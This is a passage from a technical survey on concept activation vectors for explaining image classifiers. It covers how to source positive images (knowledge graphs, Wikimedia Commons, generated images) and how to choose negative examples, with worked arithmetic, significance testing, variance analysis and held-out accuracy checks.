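### From a word to pictures through a knowledge graph

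The workflow of Tětková and colleagues uses a knowledge graph to settle a concept's meaning and level of detail before it retrieves any pictures:

1. **Choose the meaning.** The user types "house" and picks the building from a list of meanings. The list comes from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia that gives every meaning its own identifier. The fruit apple is Q89, for example, and the company Apple is Q312.
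2. **Adjust the level.** The program shows example pictures. If they are narrower or broader than the user had in mind, the user can move up the hierarchy to "building" or down to "cottage", "detached house" or "tree house".
3. **Add sub-concepts.** The program lists narrower concepts that the user may want to include, and the user confirms the meaning of each. This step is optional.
4. **Retrieve the pictures.** The program searches Wikimedia Commons, a repository of over 100 million free media files, for pictures whose tags say that they depict the chosen item or anything the graph lists under it. It then draws a random sample.

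The hierarchy can come from sources other than Wikidata. In their experiments, Tětková and colleagues mostly took it from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that experts maintain, and matched each entry to a Wikidata item. They suggest a third graph, ConceptNet, for common-sense relations such as what something consists of.

This method supplies many more pictures than a typical labelled dataset. Commons had 31,158 pictures of cats and 3,918 of bicycles, while Pascal VOC, a standard dataset of labelled photographs, had 1,080 and 552. The supply is uneven, though, with only 128 pictures of tow trucks. Commons had 1,431 pictures of apples but 192 of berries, so a random sample from both would be mostly apples. A balanced set for "fruit" requires drawing a fixed number from each sub-concept.

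The researchers tested the image workflow on objects, fruit, vehicles and sports. Tags that record what a picture depicts work well for finding images of these concepts. It is less clear how well the same search would work for stripes or blur, which contributors have less reason to tag.

### Whether another source gives the same concept

Tětková and colleagues then compared concepts learned from Commons with the same concepts learned from Pascal VOC. They used bicycle, bottle, cat, potted plant and sheep, with 200 positive pictures for each, and trained linear classifiers on the activations of data2vec, an image network. For four of the five concepts, the classifier trained on Commons was more accurate on held-out pictures. However, each classifier was tested on pictures from its own source, so the Commons pictures may have been easier to classify.

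A harder test is to learn the concept from Commons pictures and apply it to Pascal VOC. In the later layers, accuracy was 65% to 85% on Pascal VOC, compared with 80% to 90% on Commons. After data2vec was trained further on ImageNet's categories, accuracy on Pascal VOC was 73% to 97%. The concepts therefore worked fairly well as detectors on Pascal VOC.

The directions did not carry over nearly as well. The researchers compared them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Vectors for the same concept from the two sources had a similarity of only 0.15 to 0.35, or 0.2 to 0.5 after the further training. When the researchers kept the positives and only redrew the random negatives, similarity was 0.7 to 0.85. (Changing the source also changed the negatives, so the positives may not account for the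 whole difference.)

Two vectors can sort the same photographs and still point in very different directions, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions, many different boundaries separate cats from everything else. Any of these boundaries will work for a concept detector. But CCE and TCAV move activations along the vector, so a different direction can change the explanation. Even if a vector classifies new photographs accurately, a new set of positives could therefore change the explanations.

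### Agreement with the hierarchy

Researchers can also use a knowledge graph to check whether a network groups concepts as people do. Tětková and colleagues learned vectors for 27 to 43 sub-concepts each of sport, fruit and motor vehicle, leaving out any sub-concept with fewer than 50 pictures. In data2vec, the average cosine similarity was 0.43 between kinds of motor vehicle, 0.39 between kinds of fruit, 0.22 between sports, and 0.09 between sub-concepts from different groups, such as a sport and a fruit.

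They also ran an odd-one-out test. They took three sub-concepts, two of which shared a parent, and picked the pair with the most similar vectors. Random picking would choose the pair with the shared parent a third of the time. Pairs of fruits were the closest 95% of the time and pairs of vehicles 92%, but pairs of sports only 63%. The researchers suggest that sport did worse because it is a much broader concept, with more branches in the hierarchy. A second image network, ViT, gave a similar pattern.

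The vectors therefore contain information about how concepts relate. But photographs of different vehicles also share backgrounds, such as roads and car parks, which would make their vectors more similar too. The test can't distinguish the effect of these backgrounds from an understanding of what vehicles are.

### How many positive images

Published work has used anything from 10 to 300 positive images per concept:

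| Concepts | Positive images per concept |
|---|---|
| Skin hair, Abid and colleagues | 10 |
| Blur, brightness, contrast and zoom in skin photographs, Abid and colleagues | 25 |
| Concepts from search engines, De Santis and colleagues | 30 |
| Everyday photographs, Abid and colleagues | 100 |
| Colours, textures and contrast, Pfau and colleagues | 100–300 |
| Patterns from Describable Textures, De Santis and colleagues | 120 |
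| Objects, fruit, vehicles and sports, Tětková and colleagues | usually 200 |

Abid and colleagues found that the classifiers for their 170 everyday concepts became more accurate on held-out images as the number of example images grew. One hundred images were enough for all but two concepts to pass the 70% accuracy that the researchers required. "Awning" reached only 66% and "mouse" 68%, while "polka dots", "cat" and "motorbike" reached 100%.

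Studies disagree on how many positive examples are enough. De Santis and colleagues started with 120 pictures for "striped" and 75 for "steeple", then recomputed the importance scores and vectors from random subsets. With 30 pictures, the scores differed from the originals by less than 0.01 on average and the vectors pointed in almost the same direction. Even five pictures gave a rough estimate. De Santis and colleagues suggest using 30 to 50. Tětková and colleagues tried 30, 50, 200 and 1,000 and found that with 30 or 50, some concepts had low accuracy that fluctuated from layer to layer. Accuracy became stable only with about 200 and was highest with 1,000.

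The methods probably explain much of this. De Santis and colleagues used the difference of means, which only has to estimate two averages, in the last layer of one network. Tětková and colleagues looked at every layer and trained a classifier, which has to fit a weight for every activation and can easily overfit a small set. De Santis and colleagues' test was also more lenient, because it compared each subset with the full set it came from, and the two were bound to resemble each other. The test covered only two concepts.

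For a difference of means, 30 to 50 well-chosen pictures are a reasonable start, while a trained classifier needs 100 to 200. More pictures don't make up for a lack of variety, so a thousand pictures of zebras define "stripes" no better than a hundred.

### When every striped picture is a zebra

If all the positive examples for stripes are zebras, the concept vector mixes stripes with whatever else the pictures share, as explained in the previous section. This does the most harm when the class being explained is zebra, because the zebra score will then rise along the vector even if the network ignores stripes and relies on head shape.

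The remedy is to add striped shirts, awnings, fish and wallpaper, so that animals appear about as often in the positives as in the negatives. If 10% of the negatives show an animal, the difference-of-means formula from the previous section gives "animal" a weight of 0.9 when all the positives are zebras, 0.2 when 30% of them show animals, and zero when 10% do.

Pfau and colleagues say that when a researcher compares several concepts, such as red, green and blue, using examples from the pictures that the classifier is meant to sort, every class should contribute the same number of pictures to each concept. Otherwise, the red set might be full of strawberries and the green set full of frogs, and the vector for "red" would partly represent strawberries. With ten classes and 100 pictures per colour, the researcher would take the ten reddest pictures from each class instead of the 100 reddest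 overall.

Balancing the classes can mean including weak examples of a concept, because even the reddest frogs may not be very red. Some combinations of class and concept may have no pictures, so the researcher has to alter existing ones, as with the patterned clothes, or accept the imbalance. The rule also balances only the classes, so a set with equal numbers of every animal can still show all the striped ones outdoors.

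*Robust Semantic Interpretability* uses another criterion to choose between candidate sets of pictures. Pfau and colleagues shuffle the concept labels many times, compute a score from the meaningless vector each shuffle produces, and prefer the set whose scores vary least. This makes a real effect easier to distinguish from noise. It doesn't show that the pictures represent the named concept, and a uniform set of zebra pictures might do well.

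Researchers can study such mixtures more directly when they make the images themselves. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) introduces Elements, a synthetic dataset in which the user controls how concepts and classes go together. The user can then check how much a network's vectors for different concepts overlap.

Variety in the strength of a concept also matters, particularly for CCE, which scales each vector to the strongest example and penalises large weights. If the picture with the strongest stripes lies 4 units beyond the boundary, an edit of 4 units requires a weight of 1. If adding a picture at 8 units barely changes the vector's direction, the same edit requires a weight of only 0.5 and incurs half the main penalty. A single extreme picture can therefore make a concept more likely to appear in explanations.

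### Generated images

A text-to-image generator can produce pictures of nearly any concept in minutes. De Santis and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 with only the concept's name for six concepts, including pews, arches and brass. They generated 200 pictures of each and then had to remove the faulty ones by hand.

*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well generated pictures replace real ones. It uses 41 concepts: 13 patterns from Describable Textures, 10 materials from the Flickr Material Database, 10 ImageNet categories such as steeple and guitarist, and 8 concepts from image searches, such as leopard print. Each concept has 50 to 120 real pictures and a matching ImageNet class, such as Dalmatian for "dotted".

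For every concept, Flux 1.1, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 each generated 200 pictures. The prompts came from two fixed templates, one for textures and one for objects, in which only the concept's name changed. The texture template specified a realistic close-up with rich, colourful surfaces, and the object template a realistic photograph with few distractions in the background. Generating the Flux and Stable Diffusion pictures took about 12 hours in total on an ordinary graphics card. The GPT-Image-1 pictures and roughly 2,000 edited photographs together cost about $150, or about 1.5 cents per picture.

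The researchers computed vectors in the last two convolutional layers of four classifiers: VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and ConvNeXt. The averages were:

| Measure | Real pictures | Flux 1.1 | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the vector from real pictures | – | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Similarity among a concept's own pictures | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
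| Difference in importance score from real pictures | – | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Fall in importance when the concept is removed | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.016 |

A similarity of 0.54 to 0.59 corresponds to an angle of 54 to 57 degrees. That may look like fair agreement in a space where unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular. But both vectors start from the same point, the mean of the same negatives, and this alone makes them more similar. If the two vectors are equally long, with length d, the distance between their end points is

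d√(2 − 2 × 0.54) ≈ 0.96d

and for 0.59 it is about 0.91d. The average generated picture of a concept would then be almost as far from the average real picture as either is from the average negative.

Similarity differed greatly between concepts, which the averages do not show. Depending on the generator, it was between 0.71 and 0.87 for "honeycombed" and between 0.16 and 0.31 for "cast iron". A generator that works for one concept can also fail for another. For "cloister", GPT-Image-1 reached only 0.39, while Stable Diffusion reached 0.89 and Flux 0.85.

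Generated sets were also less varied. The second row of the table shows how alike the pictures of one concept are, as measured with CLIP, a vision-language model. Astolfi and colleagues found the same with the classifiers. When they split each set into two non-overlapping groups and computed a vector from each, the two vectors agreed more closely for generated pictures than for real ones, whatever the group size. Stability is therefore a misleading test of quality, because two hundred near-identical pictures give a very stable vector for a very narrow version of the concept.

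The importance scores come from Visual-TCAV, which estimates how much a concept contributes to a class. An average difference of about 0.04 is considerable because most scores from real pictures were below 0.15. For the concept "spotted" and the class Dalmatian, real pictures gave a score of 0.17 and generated ones gave between 0.02 and 0.03. The prompt may partly explain this gap, since spots on colourful surfaces don't look much like a Dalmatian's coat.

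In some cases the source of the example pictures reversed the conclusion. With real pictures, the TCAV score of "woven" for the class overskirt was 0.05, so woven texture counted against the class in nearly every overskirt picture. The score was 0.63 with pictures from Flux and 0.61 with those from GPT-Image-1, so the texture counted in favour of the class more often than not. Pictures from Stable Diffusion led to the same conclusion as real ones. These scores are averages that hide wide variation between classifiers and layers, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

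In the last test, GPT-Image-1 edited the class photographs to remove the concept, such as the grass around a golf ball. Importance then fell about twice as much for the vectors from real pictures as for those from generated ones. Part of this difference was expected, because the generated concepts generally started with lower scores. The edits seem to have worked reasonably well, since where importance fell further, the classifier's confidence in the class usually did too, with a rank correlation of 0.66.

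In all these comparisons, the real pictures serve as the correct answer, which is debatable. "Dotted" and "spotted" are close in meaning, but for the class Dalmatian, "dotted" had a TCAV score of 0.17 and "spotted" 0.94. Their real pictures came from different sources, Describable Textures and image searches. The vectors from Commons and Pascal VOC also differed, although those figures come from another method and cannot be compared directly with the 0.54 to 0.59 here. A gap between generated and real pictures therefore shows that the choice of pictures matters, but does not by itself show which set represents the concept better, although the generated pictures' lack of variety counts against them.

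### Fine-tuning and newer generators

In *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models*, Campi, De Santis and colleagues (2025) had reached a more favourable conclusion with older generators, particularly for simple concepts such as textures. They used a vision-language model to discard faulty pictures automatically, and also tried fine-tuning, or further training, a generator on a few real pictures of the concept.

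Across the 34 concepts that Campi and colleagues list, vectors from Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures had an average similarity of 0.69 to vectors from real pictures. Fine-tuning the model raised the average to 0.78. Similarity rose for 27 of the 34 concepts, including "striped" (from 0.48 to 0.92) and "pen" (from 0.32 to 0.93), but fell for "steeple" (from 0.85 to 0.75). If the real pictures used for fine-tuning came from the same collection as those used for the comparison, some of the gain may reflect that collection's style instead of the concept.

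The two studies used different concepts, prompts and filtering, so the higher figures do not mean that older generators are better. Comparisons within each study are more informative, and they provide little evidence that a more advanced generator is enough. Stable Diffusion XL, the successor to version 1.5, also averaged 0.69. GPT-Image-1, which Astolfi and colleagues describe as following instructions precisely, came no closer to the real pictures than Flux did and produced the least varied sets.

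The evidence against generated positives therefore applies only to pictures made with one fixed prompt per kind of concept, with no fine-tuning and no real pictures for guidance. Neither study tested newer generators, which may do better. The results also cannot separate the effects of the generator from those of the prompt, because all 200 pictures of a concept came from the same sentence. A researcher could instead ask for stripes on a shirt, a fish, a tent and a wall, in different light and from different distances. Repeating the comparison with such prompts would show how much of the missing variety they can restore.

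## Negative examples: random, absent and matched images

In a difference of means, the negative examples carry as much weight as the positive ones. Researchers use five kinds of negative example, and each produces a different comparison. For stripes, the choices are:

| Negatives | Comparison | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | striped pictures with ordinary pictures | the vector includes whatever else striped pictures tend to show, and some negatives have stripes |
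| Images labelled as lacking the concept | striped pictures with stripeless ones | the vector still includes whatever else striped pictures tend to show |
| Images of other concepts | stripes with dots or mesh, for example | the result depends on which other concepts are on the list |
| Matched images | striped animals on grass with plain animals on grass | suitable pictures are hard to find |
| The same image before an alteration | a picture with added stripes with its original | the editing leaves other traces |

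### An example with three activations

Suppose a layer has only three activations, which respond to stripes, animals and grass. The positive images mostly show zebras in fields, and their activations average (4, 3, 3). Random negatives average (0, 1, 1), because some show an animal or grass. Matched negatives, such as images of plain brown horses in fields, average (0, 3, 3).

| Negatives | Positives minus negatives | Unit CAV |
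|---|---|---|
| Random, (0, 1, 1) | (4, 2, 2) | (0.82, 0.41, 0.41) |
| Matched, (0, 3, 3) | (4, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

If a class's score depends only on the animal activation, its gradient is (0, 1, 0), and its sensitivity to "stripes" is 0.41 with the random negatives and 0 with the matched ones. Only the negatives differ between the two cases, and the score does not depend on stripes in either.

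Random negatives can also hide a real effect. Suppose the score for "awning" rises with stripes and falls twice as fast with animals, which gives a gradient of (1, −2, 0). With random negatives, the sensitivity to stripes is 0.82 − 2 × 0.41 = 0, so stripes seem irrelevant, whereas matched negatives give a sensitivity of 1.

Imperfect matching still helps. If the negatives average (0, 2, 2), the unit CAV is (0.94, 0.24, 0.24), and the false sensitivity of the animal class falls from 0.41 to 0.24. The negatives don't need to match the positives one by one, as long as animals and grass are equally common in both sets.

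This arithmetic assumes that each property adds a fixed amount to the activations. In a real network, stripes on fur may have a different effect from stripes on cloth, and a vector from zebras and horses describes only stripes on fur. A library meant to cover stripes in general needs matched sets in several settings, such as striped and plain shirts or striped and plain wallpaper.

### Random images

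Kim and colleagues use random images as the standard negatives for TCAV. These take almost no effort to collect and work for any concept, but they suit the broad question of how pictures with the concept differ from ordinary pictures.

Some random images will contain the concept. If they otherwise resemble the positives, they shorten the difference of means without changing its direction, just as stray pictures among the positives do. Few random images have stripes, but half might show a person or the sky. The vector for such a concept would be half as long with about the same sampling noise, so the researcher would need roughly four times as many pictures for an equally precise direction.

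Unlabelled positives among the negatives matter more for conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE), which use the classifier's boundary to decide whether a picture already shows a concept. Negatives that show the concept can push this boundary towards the positives, so that CCE treats a weakly present concept as absent and suggests adding it. Removing such pictures by hand is therefore worthwhile for common concepts.

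### Images labelled as lacking the concept

Labels keep images of the concept out of the negative set, but the two sets can still differ in other ways. For example, in *E-TCAV*, a paper on a faster approximation of TCAV, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell blond from non-blond hair. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. Over 99% of the blond people in CelebA wear no necktie, so they expected the networks to treat a necktie as evidence against blond hair. To compute the necktie vector, they used people with neckties as positives and people without neckties, instead of random images, as negatives.

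The result matched what Aslam and colleagues expected. With difference-of-means vectors, the TCAV score of "necktie" for the non-blond class was 1.00 in all 15 layers they tested across three networks. With support vector machines (SVMs), the average score ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. They conclude that both methods found the right direction.

However, most people who wear neckties are men, and in CelebA blond hair is much more common among women. The positives are therefore nearly all men, while the negatives include many women. A network that associated men with non-blond hair and ignored neckties could produce the same scores. Using only men without neckties as negatives would help distinguish the two explanations.

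### A shared negative set for skin concepts

A library can also use one negative set for many concepts. Aslam and colleagues did this for networks that detect melanoma, a skin cancer. They took eight concepts, including regular and irregular streaks and regular and irregular dots, from Derm7pt, a collection of skin photographs with medical labels. Each concept had 70 pictures. For the negatives, they pooled pictures in which one of these attributes was labeled "absent".

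Sharing one pool of negative images across the concepts requires one set instead of eight, and it makes the concepts easier to compare because they all have the same negatives. But an image chosen because it has no streaks may still show dots, so it isn't a clean negative for every concept.

Depending on the negatives, a CAV can also capture more than the concept's name suggests. Suppose one activation responds to streaks and another to irregularity. Average activations are (4, 3) for images of irregular streaks, (4, 0) for regular streaks, and (0, 0) for images with neither. If the negatives are images without streaks, the unit CAV for "irregular streaks" is (0.8, 0.6), which mainly represents the presence of streaks. If the negatives are regular streaks, it is (0, 1). A network that reacts to streaks whether or not they are regular has a sensitivity of 0.8 to the first CAV and 0 to the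 second. A dermatologist who wants to know whether the network recognises irregularity therefore needs regular streaks as the negatives.

In all three networks, the scores obtained with SVMs varied more between runs for the skin concepts than for the other image datasets. The mixed negatives may have contributed, but the skin concepts are also subtle and had only 70 pictures each, compared with 200 for the face attributes.

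### Images of other concepts and relative CAVs

Two related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar vectors when the negatives are random, because both vectors encode hair, faces and people. Kim and colleagues therefore introduced relative CAVs, which use one concept's pictures as the positives and another's as the negatives, so that whatever the two sets share largely cancels. With more than two concepts, the negatives for each are the pictures of all the others. If the concepts are striped, dotted and meshed, for example, the negatives for "striped" are the dotted and meshed pictures. They used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, including the one on stripes and zebras.

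A relative CAV can rank concepts but cannot show whether any of them matters on its own. Suppose that, with random negatives and before rescaling, a class has a sensitivity of 3 to stripes, 2 to dots and 1 to mesh. With a difference of means, the relative sensitivity is each concept's value minus the average of the other two:

| Concept | With random negatives | Relative to the other two |
|---|---|---|
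| Stripes | 3 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Dots | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Mesh | 1 | 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 |

Mesh raises the class score compared with ordinary pictures but lowers it compared with stripes and dots. If the sets are equally large, the relative values add up to zero, so unless they are all zero, at least one concept will appear to lower the score. Stripes can also appear to raise the score only because dots lower it. If the sensitivities are 0 for stripes, −2 for dots and 0 for mesh, the relative value for stripes is 0 − (−1) = 1. Classifier-based vectors don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but they are based on the same comparison.

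Each vector also depends on the other concepts in the list. Adding "checked" to the three patterns changes the negatives, and therefore the vector, for each of them. This affects any method that takes its negatives from the other concepts. Pfau and colleagues define each concept against the union of the others, and Aslam and colleagues do the same for a dataset of synthetic shapes.

Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, uses only relative vectors. The experiments mainly use a small network that reads handwritten digits, with each digit as a concept. Walker finds pairs of examples that lie on opposite sides of the boundary between two digits, then fits a vector to the directions from one member of each pair to the other. The vector for 0 depended on the digit it was compared with. The vectors from 7 to 0 and from 9 to 0 were similar, but the vector from 6 to 0 pointed in quite a different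 direction.

Relative vectors can also be added. If they are computed as differences of means and not rescaled, the vector from dots to mesh plus the vector from mesh to stripes equals the vector from dots to stripes. A researcher who stores the mean activation of each concept's images can therefore get any relative vector by subtraction, without running the images through the network again. Walker found that fitted vectors usually add up approximately too, boundary vectors more often than ordinary CAVs.

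### The same image before and after an alteration

The closest possible match for a positive image is the same image without the concept. When software can add the concept, as it can with blur or contrast, the original photographs can serve as negatives for their altered copies. Both images in each pair then have the same subject, pose and background, so these features don't distinguish the positives from the negatives.

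This also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose an activation has variance σ² in both sets, and its values in an original and its copy have correlation ρ. With n pairs,

variance of the difference of means = 2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

With two sets of n unrelated pictures, the difference between the set averages has variance 2σ² / n, where σ² is the variance within each set. Matched pairs multiply this by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two versions of a picture. If ρ is 0.95, the variance falls to a twentieth, so 10 pairs are as informative as 200 unrelated pictures on each side. But 10 pairs still show only 10 subjects, which may not be typical. The researcher should also save both versions in the same way. If only the altered copies are compressed an extra time, the vector will include traces of that compression.

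Pairs also let researchers measure a network's real sensitivity to a concept. Pfau and colleagues trained a network on images of lymph node tissue after raising the contrast of all the cancerous samples, so that contrast became a clue to cancer. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3%, which is barely visible, and recorded how the prediction changed. Their method, which takes a sizeable step along the concept vector and recomputes the prediction, correctly ordered 92% of pairs of test images by sensitivity. TCAV's gradient correctly ordered 45%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. A direction that separates two sets of pictures can therefore predict the effect of a real change, but its accuracy depends heavily on how the method uses it.

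### What TCAV's significance test detects

Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by repeating the calculation, typically 500 times, with the same positives and a new set of random negatives each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the neutral value:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs)

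They discard the concept if the difference isn't significant, and they make the threshold stricter to allow for multiple tests. In one layer of a network, for example, "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras but failed the test. In the layers that passed, "striped" was always the most important pattern.

The test works when a direction depends on which negatives are used. If dots have nothing to do with a class, the sensitivity may be slightly positive with one random set and slightly negative with another, so the scores fall on both sides of 0.5 and average out close to it.

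A confounder that is present in every run produces no such variation. In the three-activation example, the animal part of the unscaled vector is 3 − 1 = 2. If each run uses 50 random negatives and the animal activation has a standard deviation of 1, this part has a standard deviation between runs of only about 1/√50 = 0.14, so it would have to fall by 14 standard deviations to change sign. If the layers above are linear, the class that responds only to animals gets a score of 1 for stripes in all 500 runs. The concept then passes easily, and adding more runs only makes the result look more certain.

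The fixed positives cause a second problem. Suppose the researcher switches to matched negatives, which average 3 on the animal activation, but the chosen positives happen to average 3.1. The animal part is now 0.1 with the same variation of 0.14, so it is positive in about 76% of runs. An average score of 0.76 over 500 runs gives a t-value of about 14, so the result is highly significant even though it comes only from the chance choice of positives. Pfau and colleagues also found that concepts unrelated to the class passed the t-test.

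Passing the test means the result doesn't depend on which random images the researcher drew. To find out whether it depends on a confounder, the researcher has to use a different kind of negative image. If stripes still matter when the negatives are unstriped horses in fields, animals and grass can't be the explanation.

### How the size of the random set matters

Random negatives also make a concept vector vary between runs. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* calculates how much the vector varies when the set of positives is fixed and the number N of random negatives grows. This setup reflects normal practice, since concept examples are scarce and random images are plentiful.

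For a difference of means the calculation is short. The positives don't change, so all the variation comes from the mean of the N random pictures. If Σ is the covariance matrix of their activations, the variance of the vector, summed over all activations, is

total variance = trace(Σ) / N

Using ten times as many negatives therefore reduces the variance to a tenth. The paper shows that the variance of vectors from logistic regression, another linear classifier, also falls as 1/N when N is large. The proof assumes that the random pictures surround the average positive in every direction, and that the vector approaches a limit as N grows. A picture's sensitivity is the product of its gradient and the vector, so the variance of the sensitivity falls at the same rate.

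The experiments used between 10 and 300 random examples. For each number of examples, the researchers computed 50 vectors from different random draws, and they repeated the procedure ten times. They tested the image concepts of stripes, zigzags and dots in four networks, and also tested text, census data and vision-language models. In all of these tests, the variance of the vectors was roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples.

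The variance of the TCAV score, by contrast, often fell at first and then levelled off, because some pictures have a sensitivity close to zero. Using more pictures of the class doesn't average this out, since they all share one vector and their signs can flip together. If 60% of zebra pictures are clearly positive, 20% are clearly negative, and 20% flip together, the score jumps between 0.6 and 0.8 however large N is.

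Averaging over independent runs does help, and the variance then falls in proportion to the number of runs. The best use of a fixed supply of random images therefore depends on what the researcher needs:

- For a stable direction, as in CCE, a large set of negatives in a single run works best, preferably with a difference of means, which gave the least variation for a given computing time.
- For a stable TCAV score, it is better to split the same images into several smaller sets and average the scores. In the experiments, each doubling of the number of runs took about 1.5 times as long.

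Aslam and colleagues also found that TCAV scores varied less with the difference of means than with SVMs in 11 of 13 combinations of network and dataset.

In the three-activation example, though, adding more random negatives only brings the vector closer to (0.82, 0.41, 0.41), which is not the direction for stripes alone.

### Whether to exclude similar negatives

*ConEx* has an optional step that excludes negatives too similar to the positives, whereas matched negatives should resemble the positives as closely as possible. Its standard method cuts out 100 image regions that show a concept and 100 that show other concepts. The optional step compares the average activations of each candidate negative concept with those of the target and excludes the candidate if the two are too similar. The paper reports that this gave consistently better concepts, but it provides no figures and does not state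 the threshold.

Part of the improvement may come from how the paper measures quality. One of its measures is the average cosine similarity between a concept's vector and the activations of new positive examples, which doesn't depend on whether negatives score lower. In the three-activation example, a new positive at (4, 3, 3) has a similarity of 0.98 to the vector from random negatives and 0.69 to the vector from matched ones. The similarity is higher for the vector that includes animals and grass because the positives show them too.

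A second measure, which compares the vector with the gradient of the class that the concept belongs to, can have the same bias. If the zebra score has a gradient of (2, 1, 1) across the three properties, the similarity is 1.00 for the vector from random negatives and 0.82 for the matched one. The paper's other two measures track the network's predictions as concepts are revealed or hidden in a picture, so they don't favour mixed vectors as directly. But without figures, readers can't tell how much each measure improved.

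In an automatic system, excluding similar concepts from the negative examples also prevents labeling errors without anyone having to check the labels. For example, *ConEx* lists both "golden or cream coat" and "wavy fur" among its candidate concepts for golden retrievers, and the two often cover the same part of the dog. A region cut out for "wavy fur" could therefore be mislabeled as a negative example of "golden or cream coat".

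Similarity alone can't distinguish a picture that contains the concept from one that shares everything except the concept. The first should be discarded and the second is the most useful negative available, so the researcher has to check whether the concept is absent. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *SAM 3*, which presents a Meta model that finds every object in a picture matching a short phrase, such as "striped cat". For its training, they added phrases for things that were absent from a picture but easily confused with something in it.

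The correlation between the model's judgement and whether an object was actually present was 0.44 without these hard negatives and 0.68 with 30 of them per picture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training a large model is a different task from computing a concept vector, so these figures don't apply to concept vectors, but they show that very similar negatives can still be useful if someone verifies them. Verified matched negatives therefore remain the better choice for explaining a prediction, while the exclusion rule suits libraries whose labels nobody has checked.

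### Absent phrases in the SAM 3 data

The data released with SAM 3 could supply some of these negatives, because they record which phrases do not apply to a picture. To find such phrases, Carion and colleagues start with one that does apply, such as "gray Siamese cat". They take related concepts, such as "tabby cat", "dog" or "Chihuahua", from a hierarchy, and use a language model to list things that look similar. They keep a phrase only if SAM 3 wrongly finds a match for it in the picture, for example by marking the Siamese cat when asked for a tabby. People then check the absent phrases in the test data.

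The *SAM3 (Segment Anything Model 3) implementation* page offers two image collections for download, Gold and Silver, in which an absent phrase has no outlined objects. The last two rows here follow from the published totals:

| | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 15,800 | 66,100 |
| Different phrases | 51,800 | 54,600 |
| Image–phrase pairs | 168,900 | 1.8 million |
| Pairs in which the phrase is absent | 84.4% | 94.0% |
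| Average number of negative images per phrase | 2.8 | 31 |
| Average number of positive images per phrase | 0.5 | 2 |

For a typical phrase, Silver has about enough negative images to estimate a difference of means, but Gold doesn't. Neither has enough positive images, so these would have to come from another source, and the vector would include any difference in style between the sources. Common phrases probably have more images than average.

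Some of the negatives are well matched. One part of Gold swaps adjectives and nouns, so a picture of a pink rose may have "red rose" and "pink flamingo" listed as absent phrases. The picture is a good negative for "red rose", because it shows the same flower in another colour, but it isn't a reliable negative for "red", since there may be a red vase next to the rose.

Annotators for the collections checked only a handful of phrases for each picture, so an unlisted phrase may still apply, and only the explicitly negative pairs are safe to use as negative examples. The phrases describe things that an annotator can outline, which leaves out image qualities such as blur. People also disagree about what some phrases cover. On pictures with three independent annotations, Carion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between random pairs of annotators' judgements of whether the object was present.

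The SAM 3 data are therefore most useful as a source of difficult negatives for common objects, after a quick check by eye. The SAM 3 model can also help with other collections by searching random negatives for objects that shouldn't be there. On Gold, its predictions of whether an object was present correlated at 0.82 with the annotators' labels, compared with an estimated 0.94 for people, so it will miss some of these objects.

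## Testing whether the intended concept was learned

Once a researcher has computed a vector from striped and plain pictures, three separate claims about it are possible. Separability means that the network's activations differ between the two sets. Alignment means that the direction represents stripes, and not something that tends to come with them. Use means that stripes affect the network's predictions. Different tests bear on each claim:

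| Claim | Tests that bear on it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | accuracy on held-out pictures | a confounder may explain the difference |
| Alignment | sorted and optimised images, false positives, changed backgrounds, comparison with related concepts | the network may ignore the concept |
| Use | sensitivity and TCAV scores, altered pictures, networks with planted faults | if alignment is poor, the result concerns some other property |

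Earlier sections described the main tests of use, such as those on the networks trained on captioned pictures and on the 20 classifiers with planted faults. Those tests depend on alignment, the hardest of the three claims to check.

### Held-out accuracy

High accuracy on the training pictures doesn't show that a classifier has learned the intended concept. When a layer has more activations than there are pictures, a linear classifier can separate almost any two sets of pictures, even random ones. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained classifiers for 148 concepts with 50 positive and 50 negative pictures each, and every classifier sorted its training pictures perfectly. Researchers therefore set some pictures aside and test the classifier on those.

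All but two of the 170 concepts for CCE reached the held-out accuracy of 0.7 that Abid and colleagues required. They justify this threshold by saying that it "works well empirically". "Flag" and "bag" only just passed, with 70%, while "awning" failed with 66%. Most of the published accuracies are multiples of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 held-out pictures per concept. With that many pictures, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the difference between "awning" and "flag" could easily be chance. Passing the test does rule out guessing, since random guesses would get 35 or more of 50 pictures right only about once in 300 tries.

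A concept classifier can fail because the example images are bad, or because the network does not represent the concept, represents it in a way that no flat boundary can capture, or represents it in a different layer. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers for colours were accurate in every layer, while those for objects and people improved in the higher layers.

Passing the 0.7 accuracy threshold is weak evidence that a classifier has learned the intended concept. Suppose 90% of the pictures with cars show a road, and so do 30% of those without. A classifier that detects only roads would be right on 90% of the positives and 70% of the negatives, or 80% overall, so it would pass. Testing on held-out pictures doesn't reveal the problem, because roads appear with cars just as often in those pictures.

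### Looking at what a vector responds to

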